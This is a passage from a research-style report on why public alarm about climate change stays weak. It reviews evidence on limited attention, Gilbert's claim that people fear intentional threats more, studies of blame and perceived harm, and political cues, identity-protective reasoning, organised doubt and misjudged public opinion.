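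Environmental issues also fell in priority. In *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*, Beiser-McGrath (2022) used the British Election Study, which interviewed the same people in November 2019 and June 2020. The share who named climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point. On a 0 to 10 scale between protecting the environment and economic growth, answers moved 0.26 points towards growth on average. Evensen and colleagues also ran their second survey in June 2020, and found that Britons thought climate change was about as serious as before. Together, the two studies suggest that an issue can lose priority even when people think it is just as serious.

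Both changes in priority were small, and some of the decline results from the format of the questions. A person who can name only one most important issue has to drop climate change to name the pandemic, however much attention she can give to both. People also had good reasons to change their answers. A voter who thinks about the climate as often as before might still want the government to save jobs first when the economy has just collapsed. Limited public money would explain her answer, without any limit on her worry or attention.

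Beiser-McGrath's results fit this explanation quite well. People who had not been concerned about their living costs before the pandemic but had since become highly concerned shifted strongly towards prioritising growth. People who were unemployed both before and during the pandemic shifted towards the environment. Beiser-McGrath suggests that the people who put the economy first were mostly trying to protect what they had. Worry about money could also have displaced their worry about the environment, which the Norwegian study would have missed because it asked only about infection.

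Not everyone put the environment aside. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* describes a survey from the summer of 2020 in which 634 Belgian parents rated how much they agreed that green measures should wait to save the economy. Their average answer was 2.47 on a scale from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), so they leaned slightly against waiting. They were better educated than most Belgians, which may have made them more sympathetic to environmental policy.

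The evidence on more recent crises is less detailed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites a study in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts, but it judges the evidence for a finite pool to be mixed. American polls from 2026 fit a limit on attention or priority better than a limit on worry. Voters ranked climate change last, behind issues such as the economy and the war in Iran, yet worry about it was close to a record high. If worry were limited, a war and high prices should have reduced worry about climate change. But these polls did not follow the same people over time, and worry might have been higher without the war.

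A limit on attention fits this report's definition of alarm, because people must find an issue salient as well as worrying before they demand action. If worry were finite, a campaign that made people more afraid of air pollution would make them less afraid of something else. If attention is limited instead, people may stay worried about an issue for years without thinking of it when they vote, and a campaigner's main task is to remind them. Critics who say that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does are also assuming a finite pool, and researchers have tested their claim in an experiment.

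However, limited attention explains why some issues must be neglected, but not why climate change is neglected so often. American voters ranked it last of seven issues in 2022, when the worst of the pandemic was over, so the pandemic can't be the main reason. If attention returned to old issues as soon as a crisis passed, climate change should have regained more of it by then. In an older example from the Belgian study, a United Nations conference declared in 1972 that the environment should dominate politics in the years ahead, but an economic crisis that began the following year pushed it off the international agenda until a UN report in 1987. Fourteen years is longer than any one recession, which suggests that an issue needs some new event to bring it back. A pandemic produces new cases and deaths every day, while a slow hazard may produce no news for months.

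## Threats from intentional agents and from impersonal hazards

Climate change may so often get less attention than other issues because no enemy is causing it. People may respond more strongly to a danger when someone means to hurt them, or has at least done something wrong, than when it comes from a process with no aims.

### Gilbert's four features

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert made the best-known version of this argument in a Los Angeles Times essay, which he reprinted on his Random House blog as *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006). He argued that the human brain evolved to respond to threats that are intentional, immoral, immediate and abrupt. He wrote that terrorism has all four features and global warming has none.

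Gilbert thinks intention matters because humans are social animals, whose survival has long depended on working out what other people know, want and plan. His example is anthrax, which killed almost no one each year but worried people more than influenza, which killed between 250,000 and 500,000. Both diseases can kill quickly, so this example separates intention from timing better than comparing terrorism with climate change does. But anthrax is also less familiar than influenza, and people who catch it are much more likely to die.

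Gilbert argues that moral anger and disgust make people act. All societies have moral rules about food and sex, but none has one about atmospheric chemistry. He suggests that millions of people would be protesting if eating kittens caused climate change.

The other two features resemble explanations that researchers have tested separately. People duck a baseball within milliseconds, but the ability to anticipate distant dangers evolved much more recently. They also miss slow changes, such as a refrigerator's hum that rises in pitch over several weeks. The evidence that people get used to gradual warming is fairly good, but attempts to make climate change seem closer have had little effect on behavior. Gilbert's claims about intention and immorality still need testing.

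### Why climate change rarely feels wrong

Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff developed the moral part of the argument in *Climate change and moral judgement* (2012), a review of research on morality. They gave six reasons why people seldom feel that climate change is wrong:

- It is abstract and complicated, so people have to reason their way to a moral view.
- Nobody sets out to change the climate, and people are slower to condemn unintended harm.
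- People who learn that they contribute to it may feel guilty, and then defend themselves by playing down the problem or their part in it.
- Uncertainty about the damage leaves room for wishful thinking.
- Campaigners usually appeal to fairness and the prevention of harm, which tend to persuade liberals more than conservatives, who also value loyalty, authority and purity.
- Many of the victims live far away or have not been born yet.

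The explanations based on intention and guilt probably apply to different people. People who think nobody is at fault have nothing to feel guilty about, so only those who understand the accusation would become defensive. This matters to campaigners who want to give climate change a villain. One reader who replied to Gilbert in the Los Angeles Times' *We are the villain* (2006) argued that we are already that villain. If Markowitz and Shariff are right about guilt, telling people this could make them defensive without making them more alarmed.

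### Four differences between an attack and an earthquake

A terrorist attack differs from an earthquake in at least four ways. A person causes it, that person intends the harm, others can blame him for it, and he can change his plans when they protect themselves. Gilbert's comparison does not separate these features, but many hazards have only some of them.

| Hazard | Do people cause it? | Does anyone intend the harm? | Is anyone clearly to blame? | Does it adapt to defences? |
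|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crash caused by a drunk driver | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Climate change | Yes | No | People disagree | No |
| Drug-resistant bacteria | Partly | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Earthquake | No | No | No | No |

Most people blame a drunk driver who kills a child, even though he did not mean to hurt anyone, but few people would blame a driver who killed a child during a first, unexpected seizure. A hazard can also adapt without having aims. For example, bacteria that survive an antibiotic multiply, so the drug gradually stops working. AI systems are harder to classify because they can adapt and may also seem to have aims.

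Climate change is hard to classify as either intentional or accidental. People burn coal to get electricity, but many of them know that burning it warms the planet, so the damage is a foreseen side effect. People seem to judge side effects less harshly than harm that someone inflicts directly. *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications of a 2002 experiment by Royzman and Baron, one with 46 students in Hong Kong and one with 314 Americans recruited online. Both found this preference for indirect harm, with moderate effects of just under half a standard deviation.

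People can also think something is immoral when nobody intends any harm, as in Gilbert's example of eating kittens. Young and Saxe (2011) found that people thought it much worse to poison a colleague's coffee deliberately than by accident. Intention made no such difference to their judgments of someone who ate their own dead dog. This suggests that disgust could turn people against a hazard that nobody intended. But *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) describes the findings in this area as inconsistent. It proposes that the stories participants judged may be responsible, since eating a dog is much stranger than poisoning coffee and also differs in who gets hurt.

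### Does intended harm seem larger?

Most people think it is worse to hurt someone on purpose than by accident. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) tested whether people also think the harm itself is larger when it is intentional.

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes an experiment in which 80 participants read about a company that shared its profits with its employees. Its chief executive made a bad investment, which cost the employees part of their pay. Some participants read that he had made a mistake, and others that he had done it on purpose so that employees would work harder. The employees lost the same amount in both versions, but participants who read that he did it on purpose thought the cut did more damage to the employees and their families.

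This could be a reasonable judgment. Employees who learn that their boss deliberately cut their pay may also lose trust in him and worry that he will do it again.

A second design is less open to this interpretation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, participants read about a town with a severe water shortage, then estimated the total of a series of losses that appeared quickly on a screen, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. Those who thought a drought had caused the shortage were within about $100 of the right answer. Those who thought a man had diverted the water on purpose overestimated it by about $2,200. The bias persisted when participants were paid for accuracy, and when they had a separate space for punitive damages, where they could have expressed disapproval without changing the total.

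This is good evidence that people's simple arithmetic is distorted when there is a culprit, but it is less clear that his intention is the cause. The man differs from the drought in several ways, since he is human, acts on purpose and deserves blame. To isolate intention, the experiment would also need a version in which someone diverted the water by mistake. The study of the chief executive does compare a deliberate act with a mistake, but it asks people for their opinion of the damage instead of a sum that has a right answer.

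Ames and Fiske concluded that participants exaggerated the harm because they wanted to blame someone. In their statistical analysis, the desire to blame accounted for the whole effect. A follow-up, *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, also measured that desire through behaviour, recording how much effort people put into blaming, and how quickly and for how long they did it.

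*The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports a similar result among judges, attorneys and a comparison group, who rated how harmful various actions were on a scale from 1 to 9. All three groups rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones, even though the researchers had matched the range of harms in the two sets of cases. Intention accounted for about half of the variation that remained after setting other factors aside. Judges and attorneys rated intentional harms about as severely as the comparison group did, but rated accidental harms as less severe.

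*The Aversive Racism Theory of Cultural Appropriation* asked Black and White participants how much harm an act of cultural appropriation did. Their average rating was 4.49 when the person responsible had bad intentions, 2.99 when participants read nothing about intentions, and 2.32 when the intentions were good. Bad intentions raised the rating by more than twice as much as good intentions lowered it. However, much of the harm in cultural appropriation may be the insult, and an insult can hurt more when it is deliberate.

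When asked how harmful an action was, participants in both studies may also have let their moral disapproval influence their answers. Intention strongly affects judgments of right and wrong. In *Moral contamination*, the average immorality rating for knocking a child to the ground and breaking their arm was 6.14 when the act was intentional and 0.56 when it was not. The water experiment is more convincing because participants only had to add up dollars.

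Even if intention makes harm seem larger, it cannot explain much of Gilbert's comparison between anthrax and influenza. If people thought each anthrax death was ten times as bad because someone intended it, influenza would still be far worse, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. Intention would also have to affect something else, such as how often people think about a hazard. These experiments did not measure that, because every participant was already reading about the harm when asked about it.

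### The same dead birds from two causes

People may also react more strongly to harm that humans cause, even if nobody intends it. Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) tested this in four experiments in *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards*. In one pair of scenarios, described in a later presentation (Siegrist, 2018), a large amount of oil leaked into the sea either from an oil platform or through cracks in the seabed. Both leaks killed more than 1,200 birds, but participants judged the outcome more negatively when humans were the cause. Research from the early 1990s had similarly found that environmental emergencies upset people more when humans caused them.

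Nobody spills oil from a platform to kill birds, so intention cannot explain the difference. Blame could still explain it, because participants may have assumed that the oil company was careless. Testing this would require a version in which the company had taken every reasonable precaution. Participants may also have been thinking about preventing future spills. A government can make platforms safer but can do little about cracks in the seabed, so it would be sensible to be more upset about the platform.

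Siegrist and Sütterlin attribute the result to affect. In another test, they gave participants identical information about the risks of nuclear and solar power, and the participants judged nuclear more negatively. Both are human technologies, so the difference cannot come from a preference for nature over people. Existing feelings about a hazard seem to change how people interpret new information about it. The human cause of an oil spill may matter for the same reason, if people have worse feelings about oil companies than about the seabed.

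These results suggest that climate change should alarm people more than a natural change in temperature would. They also suggest that it matters whether people believe humans are the cause, and many Americans do not. Someone who blames natural cycles may see the same floods as bad luck. But many people who accept the human cause still rank climate change low among their concerns. For the lack of an enemy to explain this, it would have to reduce alarm more than the human cause increases it.

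### American reactions to terrorism and climate change

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, started from the same puzzle as Gilbert but put much less weight on the presence of an enemy. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States responded aggressively to terrorism but did very little about climate change. Sunstein points out that the Iraq War alone cost the country more than the expected cost of complying with the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions and that the United States never ratified.

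According to Sunstein, Americans were making a rough comparison of costs and benefits. They believed that fighting terrorism would make them much safer in the near future at an acceptable cost. They expected climate policy to do little for Americans any time soon, and were not willing to pay much for it. He argues that four things influenced this comparison:

- availability, because examples of terrorism came easily to mind after the attacks
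- probability neglect, the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is
- outrage
- myopia, or giving too little weight to the future

Of these influences, only outrage requires someone to be angry with. People can vividly remember a hurricane and fear an unlikely nuclear accident, even though nobody causes either on purpose. Comparing terrorism with climate change cannot show how much each influence matters, because all of them make terrorism more alarming.

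Some of the beliefs Sunstein describes were also fairly accurate. The Kyoto Protocol would have slowed warming only slightly on its own, and much of the benefit would have gone to other countries and later generations. A well-informed American who cared only about people then living in the United States could reasonably have put terrorism first. The Iraq War is harder to defend this way, since it is far from clear that the war made Americans safer from terrorists.

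Sunstein predicted that Americans would support significant steps on climate change only if these seemed cheap, or if new information, perhaps from a dramatic event, convinced them that they would soon benefit greatly. Later evidence on dramatic events is discouraging, since concern did not rise even among people who went through Hurricane Helene. Cheaper action may be more promising, because the cost of solar and wind power has fallen greatly since 2007. Sunstein's account explains this better than Gilbert's focus on the lack of an enemy, which lower costs would not change.

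### When fear of an enemy is rational

Past deaths are a worse guide to the future when an enemy is involved. This limits what critics of the public's fear of terrorism can show when they compare its death toll with that of ordinary hazards, as they often do. If a country sees a 10% chance that a hostile group exists which would kill 1,000 people a year, it should expect 100 deaths a year on average. If an attack then proves that the group exists, the expected number for the next year rises to 1,000. But if earthquakes kill 100 people a year on average at a constant rate, one more earthquake should not change the forecast. The country would be right to become more worried after the attack than after the earthquake, even if both had killed the same number of people.

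Attackers also respond to what their targets do. If airports improve security, terrorists may attack trains. A low death toll might mean that the threat was always small, or that expensive precautions are working. A strong response can also deter further attacks, but not earthquakes. *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* suggests that noticing intentions helps people predict and control what others do. If so, paying special attention to deliberate harm may be a useful habit that misleads people only in unusual tasks, such as adding up the cost of a water shortage.

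This argument justifies some additional fear of enemies, but not necessarily as much as people feel. Adaptation can also make precautions less valuable, because protecting airports saves fewer lives if attackers target trains instead. Attackers may want to cause fear. Sunstein (2003), in *Terrorism and Probability Neglect*, argues that terrorists exploit people's neglect of probability to create more fear than the expected harm justifies.

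Fear of terrorism can itself do great harm. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) cites an estimate by Ito and Lee that fear reduced demand for air travel by as much as 30% after the September 11 attacks. Some of those travellers presumably drove instead, which is more dangerous per mile. Alarm about enemies also fades. In surveys by Herron and Jenkins-Smith, almost 50% of Americans strongly agreed in 2001 that the government must stop terrorism even if it intruded on some people's rights and privacy. By 2003 the share was 30%, still substantial but a large drop in two years.

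Impersonal hazards can also escalate. Carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so continued emissions make the planet warmer whether or not anyone intends it. Bacteria adapt to the drugs doctors use against them. If people feared enemies only because enemies adapt and escalate, they should worry about these hazards too. Drug resistance gets little public attention, which suggests that adaptation alone does not cause alarm.

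### What the evolutionary story predicts

Gilbert attributes the four features to our ancestors' lives in hunter-gatherer groups, where the greatest threat was "a man with a stick." People who quickly noticed what such a man was planning would have been more likely to survive.

It is plausible that people evolved to fear intentional agents more than impersonal hazards, but ancestral humans also faced disease, hunger, storms and predators. If evolution prepared people to fear what killed their ancestors, it should have prepared them to fear several threats that involve no human enemy. The theory therefore needs a reason why intention would matter more than, say, signs of infection. Without a good estimate of what killed early humans, it is easy to choose whichever ancestral danger fits the modern fear.

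A tendency to look for intentions might also have the opposite effect from the one Gilbert claims. Mistaking an enemy for the wind can be fatal, but the reverse mistake does little harm, so evolution might have made people see intentions where there are none. Many societies have explained storms and droughts as the work of angry gods. If people invent agents so readily, it is unclear why they would not invent one for climate change.

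The theory also explains little about differences between countries, because people everywhere share the same evolutionary history. Marc Tannenhaus, another reader who replied to Gilbert in the Los Angeles Times, pointed out that gasoline cost more than twice as much in Europe as in the United States, and that Europeans bought efficient cars and drove less. This is weak evidence of greater alarm about the climate, since Europeans also live in denser cities and their governments taxed fuel long before most voters had heard of global warming. But willingness to pay to fight warming varies enormously between countries, and a shared human brain could at most explain why the average is not higher, not why countries differ so much.

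Gilbert may also have fitted his explanation to the facts afterwards. He wrote that he was not sure he had ever consciously thought about the question until a newspaper editor asked him why people weren't "freaking out" about global warming, and that the answers then came quickly. Those answers could still be right, but terrorism and climate change differ in dozens of ways, including how easily television can show them and how much it costs to respond. Anyone who compares only these two can find four differences that seem to explain why one causes more alarm.

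Researchers could test this better by describing unfamiliar hazards to people and varying the four features independently. With two versions of each feature, this would take 2⁴ = 16 descriptions. They could then measure how much each feature adds to worry, and whether people still think of the hazard a month later. Even a clear result would leave the evolutionary part untested, because people could have learned to pay attention to villains from films, news and their own lives.

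### Pandemics and drunk driving

Real hazards that have only some of the four features provide a rougher test. The entries below are approximate, and some are debatable.

| Hazard | Intentional | Seen as immoral | Immediate | Abrupt | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| COVID-19 in 2020 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Seasonal influenza | No | No | Yes | Partly | Weak |
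| Drunk driving before the 1980s | No | Less often | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Drunk driving since then | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stronger |
| Climate change | No | By some people | Partly | No | Widespread worry, low priority |

The alarm over COVID-19 shows that people can become alarmed without an enemy. Gilbert's theory could still explain that alarm because the pandemic was immediate and abrupt, but Gilbert does not specify how many of the features a threat needs or which matter most. If two are enough, almost any sudden danger will qualify, whether or not anyone intended it.

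Influenza is also immediate, but it causes much less alarm than COVID-19 did. Its familiarity may be part of the reason, since it returns every winter and most people recover. A simpler explanation may be that COVID-19 was more dangerous. WHO's estimate of excess deaths in the pandemic averages about 5.5 million a year, at least 11 times Gilbert's figure for influenza.

Some people believed that someone had created the virus on purpose, which fits the idea that people look for intentions behind a threat. Others made the pandemic a moral issue by blaming neighbours who ignored the rules. In Byrd and Białek's experiments, moral beliefs predicted compliance with health advice better than the messages did. Blame may therefore have helped sustain the response, even though people would have feared the virus without it.

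Drunk driving is a better test of the moral part of the theory, because people came to judge it more harshly while the hazard stayed much the same. Americans had known for decades that alcohol caused crashes, but many treated these crashes as accidents. In 1980 a drunk driver killed Candy Lightner's 13-year-old daughter, Cari, in California, and Lightner founded the group that became Mothers Against Drunk Driving. The group blamed drunk-driving deaths on the people who chose to drive drunk, and it pressed for tougher laws. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol.

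The public turned against drunk driving without having to believe that drunk drivers wanted to kill people. Blame for recklessness was apparently enough, which suggests that people can see a hazard as immoral even when nobody intends the harm, as terrorists do. No ancient rule covers drinking and driving, just as none covers the atmosphere, so this history also counts against the idea that people's moral feelings about a hazard are fixed.

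The moral argument might have achieved much less without the campaign's other advantages. The campaign gave the public identifiable victims and grieving parents to speak for them, and it made demands that legislators could easily meet. Drivers could also easily behave better by taking a taxi or letting a sober friend drive.

Campaigners could probably blame drunk drivers more easily than they could blame people who contribute to climate change. Most voters could condemn drunk drivers without condemning themselves. Almost everyone in a rich country burns fossil fuels, so a campaign that blamed the people responsible would accuse most of the voters it needed to persuade. Campaigners can blame oil companies instead, but those companies have far more money and political influence than drunk drivers had.

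## Political and social explanations for weak alarm

The campaign against drunk driving changed how Americans judged a familiar hazard, although human nature presumably stayed the same. That change and the differences between countries are a problem for Gilbert's evolutionary explanation and for the other psychological explanations. Political and social explanations start from things that vary, such as what politicians say and who pays for publicity.

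### What a shared psychology cannot explain

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The psychological mechanisms behind weak alarm are much the same in everyone.
2. Alarm about climate change differs greatly between parties, countries and decades.
3. Something that is the same everywhere cannot explain a difference.
4. So these mechanisms cannot explain why some groups are more alarmed than others.

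Plenty of evidence supports the second premise. According to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*, the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% by 2010. In Gallup polls from 2007 and 2008 that Weber and Stern cite, 91% of people in Japan and 81% in Argentina accepted that humans were changing the climate, compared with 49% in the United States and 48% in the United Kingdom. Belief varied much less between countries in the more recent 63-country study, but stated willingness to pay still differed widely in the survey by Andre and colleagues.

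The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the same mechanism can have different results in different circumstances. For example, everyone may respond to memories of disaster, but people in some countries have more disasters to remember. However, such differences in experience cannot explain much of the gap between Democrats and Republicans who live in the same state and have the same weather.

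Defenders of the psychological accounts can also reply that a shared psychology sets a low default, which politics then raises or lowers. In its simplest form:

A = d + s

A is a group's alarm about a hazard, d is the default level that the hazard would produce in anyone, and s is what politics and society add or take away. If we compare two parties, d cancels out:

A₁ − A₂ = s₁ − s₂

So differences between parties cannot show whether the default level of alarm is low. To find out, researchers would have to compare hazards instead of groups, for example a slow hazard and a sudden one, each of which both parties take equally seriously. Radon is a rough test because American politicians seldom argue about it. People may still fear it too little, which would fit a low default, but the reason could also be that no politician has tried to alarm them about it.

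### Cues from leaders and the news

Few people can check climate science for themselves, so most rely on others to tell them how serious the problem is. Political scientists use the term elite cues for the signals that politicians and other prominent people give about an issue. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tested whether such cues explain the changes in American concern between 2002 and 2010. They combined 74 surveys into an index with one value for each quarter, and compared it with five possible influences:

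- extreme weather
- scientific information available to the public
- the amount of media coverage
- elite cues
- campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides

*Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), a press release from Ohio State University, explains how the researchers measured some of these factors. They measured elite cues by counting congressional press statements, hearings and votes on climate bills. They measured campaigning by counting climate stories in environmental and conservative magazines, and mentions in the New York Times of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary. They also allowed for economic growth, unemployment, oil prices and American war deaths.

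An index that roughly matches the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005. It rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, when prominent Republicans such as John McCain were working with Democrats on climate legislation. By the end of 2008 it was below 45 again, after Republicans in Congress had turned against environmental bills and the economy had begun to shrink. Cues from political leaders and the state of the economy had the largest effects on the index, while extreme weather had none. Media coverage also had an effect, but it mostly followed political leaders and the economy.

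Nine years of quarterly data provide only 36 values, which is few for estimating so many influences. The recession and the political split came at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Politicians read polls and may speak about the climate more when voters are already worried. A national index could also miss a flood that frightened people in one state.

More recent data suggest the theory needs revising. The parties in Congress have moved further apart since 2010, yet more Americans worried a great deal in 2026 than in 2007. If worry depended on leaders agreeing, it should have fallen. People more likely follow the leaders of their own party, so a divided Congress would divide the public without necessarily making it less worried overall.

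*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) provides better evidence that cues matter. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, conservatives who followed politics were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Later, following the news became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts. It had no influence on their doubts about evolution, another subject on which they disagree with scientists, so the news does not simply make conservatives distrust science. The United States was the only country Tesler studied where political interest predicted both more doubt among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

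Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, found a similar pattern in Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Americans seemed to divide by party only as they learned about the issue and their leaders' views on it.

Cues from politicians can also reduce concern among the other party's supporters. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 polls to track climate scepticism, and linked its growth among Republicans especially to cues from Democratic politicians. They argue that Republicans reacted against the other party. Brulle and colleagues, by contrast, found that concern rose in 2009 when Democrats in Congress called for action. Both could be right if the same speeches raised concern among Democrats more than they lowered it among Republicans.

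Public alarm may depend on who delivers a warning as well as on whether people can feel the danger. Experiments can test this by keeping the hazard the same and changing who is said to believe in it. Tesler ran one in a national survey, and the results suggest that Americans would be less sceptical of human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress accepted it.

But political cues may work through feelings. *Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* followed the same Americans through the 2016 presidential election and found that belief in climate change fell immediately after Donald Trump won, while feelings about the Republican Party became warmer. If people accept a message because they like the messenger, they are using something like the affect heuristic, and politics determines what the feeling is about.

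News organisations could also weaken alarm about slow hazards independently of politicians. Weber and Stern point out that American news media prefer breaking stories to slow or chronic problems. A hazard that produces no events would then get little coverage, even if audiences were ready to worry about it. Researchers could separate the effect of coverage from audiences' own reactions by giving people equal amounts of news about a slow and a sudden hazard. If the slow one still caused less alarm, journalists' habits would not be the whole reason.

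### Protecting one's place in a group

Poor knowledge of science or weak skill with numbers does not seem to explain why some people worry less about climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answer basic science questions and solve 14 numerical problems. Those who knew more science were very slightly less worried (a correlation of −0.05), as were those who were better with numbers (−0.09). Less concerned people got 12.6 of the 22 questions right on average, and more concerned people got 12.3, according to a commentary from the Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group.

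Values mattered far more. People who favoured social hierarchy and disliked collective interference rated the risk at 3.15 on average, while those who favoured equality and collective responsibility rated it at 7.4. The gap was wider among people who scored higher on science and numeracy, because concern rose slightly with scores in the egalitarian group (0.08) and fell slightly in the hierarchical one (−0.12).

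Kahan and colleagues attribute weak alarm to identity-protective reasoning, which means interpreting evidence so as to stay on good terms with one's group. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City may lose friends if he worries aloud about the climate, and so may an English professor in Boston who calls the scientific consensus a hoax. People who reason well are better at finding evidence for what their group believes and explaining away evidence against it.

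This explanation is plausible, but the study did not observe anyone protecting an identity. The correlations within the two groups are also tiny, each accounting for less than 1.5% of the variation in concern, so most of the gap has little to do with reasoning skill. People with high scores may simply follow the news more closely and hear more from leaders they trust. People who trust different experts can also reach different conclusions while trying to get the answer right. Paying people for accurate answers would help distinguish these explanations, because if the gap shrinks, it probably came partly from a wish to side with one's group.

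The results count more strongly against the idea that people underreact because they cannot handle statistics. That idea predicts more concern among people who are good with numbers, whatever their values. The implications for risk as feelings are less clear, since someone can rate a risk at 8 out of 10 without being afraid. Kahan and colleagues accept that weak feelings about remote dangers may matter too.

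### Ideology and experience as predictors

Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, combined 25 polls and 171 academic studies from 56 countries. The table shows some of the average correlations with belief in climate change. The last column shows the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in belief that it accounts for.

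| Predictor | Correlation with belief | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in scientists | 0.37 | 13% |
| Change in local weather, measured or perceived | 0.34 | 11% |
| Intending to vote for a more liberal party | 0.30 | 9% |
| Support for free markets | −0.30 | 9% |
| Hierarchical values | −0.26 | 7% |
| Tested knowledge | 0.25 | 6% |
| Describing oneself as liberal | 0.15 | 2% |
| Education | 0.12 | 1% |
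| Experience of extreme weather | 0.05 | 0.3% |

Hornsey and colleagues conclude that values, ideologies and political orientation predict belief in climate change better than factors such as education and experience of extreme weather. Their results broadly support this, but tested knowledge predicted belief about as well as hierarchical values did. This weakens any general claim from Kahan's study that knowledge makes no difference. The two results may differ because Kahan's participants answered general questions about physics and biology, and rated risk instead of belief.

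Experience also appears to have a strong effect in studies of local weather changes rather than extreme events, but some of these studies asked people what changes they had noticed, and belief can affect memory. Weber and Stern describe Illinois farmers who tried to recall the weather of the previous seven growing seasons. Those who believed the climate was changing remembered a trend, while those who believed it was constant remembered none. Both groups made errors of about the same size.

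The figure for party comes only from polls in the United States and Australia, although the meta-analysis covers 56 countries. The weaker figure for ideology draws partly on an international survey of 32 countries. Hornsey and colleagues infer that belief depends more on party loyalty than on underlying ideology, but the figures may differ only because the United States and Australia are unusually divided.

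To test fairly whether experience or ideology shapes people's views more, researchers would follow people of both parties before and after a disaster. If experience matters more, their views should move closer together. So far, the lack of any rise in concern after Hurricane Helene favours the ideological explanation.

None of these figures measures alarm. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.21 with support for putting a price on carbon, and 0.17 with private actions such as saving energy. Ideology therefore explains well why some Americans doubt climate change, but it explains much less about why those who believe in it so often put other issues first.

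### Organised doubt

A dislike of regulation does not automatically make people doubt climate science. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, from AI Impacts, a research group that mostly studies AI, points out that the gap between the American parties on the environment shrank during the 1980s and widened only after 1990. In 1992 the first President Bush's administration supported the United Nations climate treaty, which was popular enough that the Senate approved it without a recorded vote. Britain's Conservatives kept supporting environmental policy after the Republicans stopped. Something must have linked free-market views to climate doubt in the United States before it did in Britain.

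One possible explanation is a campaign by people with money at stake. Weber and Stern describe an American movement funded by some large oil and gas companies and wealthy conservatives, and run mostly by conservative think tanks. Several of its best-known scientists had earlier worked on the tobacco industry's campaign to play down the dangers of smoking. The movement argued that the science was too uncertain to justify expensive action, and reporters who wanted to cover both sides repeated its claims.

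This explanation is compatible with the psychological ones. According to Weber and Stern, the movement portrayed climate risks as natural, familiar and unlikely, all of which make people less afraid of a hazard. Wording can also affect how people respond to policies. In an experiment they cite, 65% of Republicans were willing to pay a fee on airline tickets when it was called a carbon offset, but only 27% when it was called a carbon tax.

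The evidence that the campaign existed is much stronger than the evidence that it changed many minds. The Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research centre, notes that in this "Merchants of Doubt" account the news media share the blame with the companies, because the campaign needed journalists to pass on its message. Merkley and Stecula put more weight on what Democratic politicians said. Comparing countries also weakens the case that the campaign changed minds. Until shortly before 2011, books denying climate change came almost entirely from the United States, but in 2007 and 2008 people in Britain were no more likely than Americans to accept that humans were the cause.

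The best test would use records of when and where the campaign spent its money. If doubt grew first in the places that received the most publicity, psychology that everyone shares could not explain that pattern. Even then, the campaign might have had more effect on members of Congress than on the public.

### Misjudging what other people think

People often judge whether something is dangerous by how others react, especially when the danger is complicated or slow. If nobody else seems worried, they may conclude there is little to worry about, or keep their worry to themselves. The average person in Andre and colleagues' survey underestimated their compatriots' willingness to pay. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) found in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* that Americans also underestimate how much others worry about climate change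 and support climate policy.

Researchers asked 6,119 Americans in 2021 to estimate what percentage of the country held various views, then compared the estimates with that year's polls.

| View | Average estimate | Share in polls |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 43% | 66% |
| Support a carbon tax that reduces other taxes | 37% | 67% |
| Support solar and wind power on public land | 43% | 80% |
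| Support fully renewable electricity by 2035 | 40% | 66% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 38% | 66% |

Between 79% and 88% of participants guessed too low on each item. They were just as wrong about their own state as about the country. Guessing towards the middle of the scale cannot fully explain this, because it would give averages near 50%, and the actual averages were clearly lower.

Polls may overstate support, though, because some people may hide their doubts from pollsters. If so, the public's guesses about support are less wrong than they seem. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* tested for hidden doubts in Germany and the United States with list experiments, in which people say how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones. Researchers add a sensitive statement to the list for half of them, and the difference between the two groups' averages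 shows what share of people agree with it.

Like a shared psychology, the error is too widespread to explain much of the difference between parties. Every demographic group that Sparkman and colleagues examined underestimated by at least 20 percentage points, and the gap ranged from about 22 points among very liberal people to 33 among very conservative people. The error may, though, help keep the default level of alarm low for everyone.

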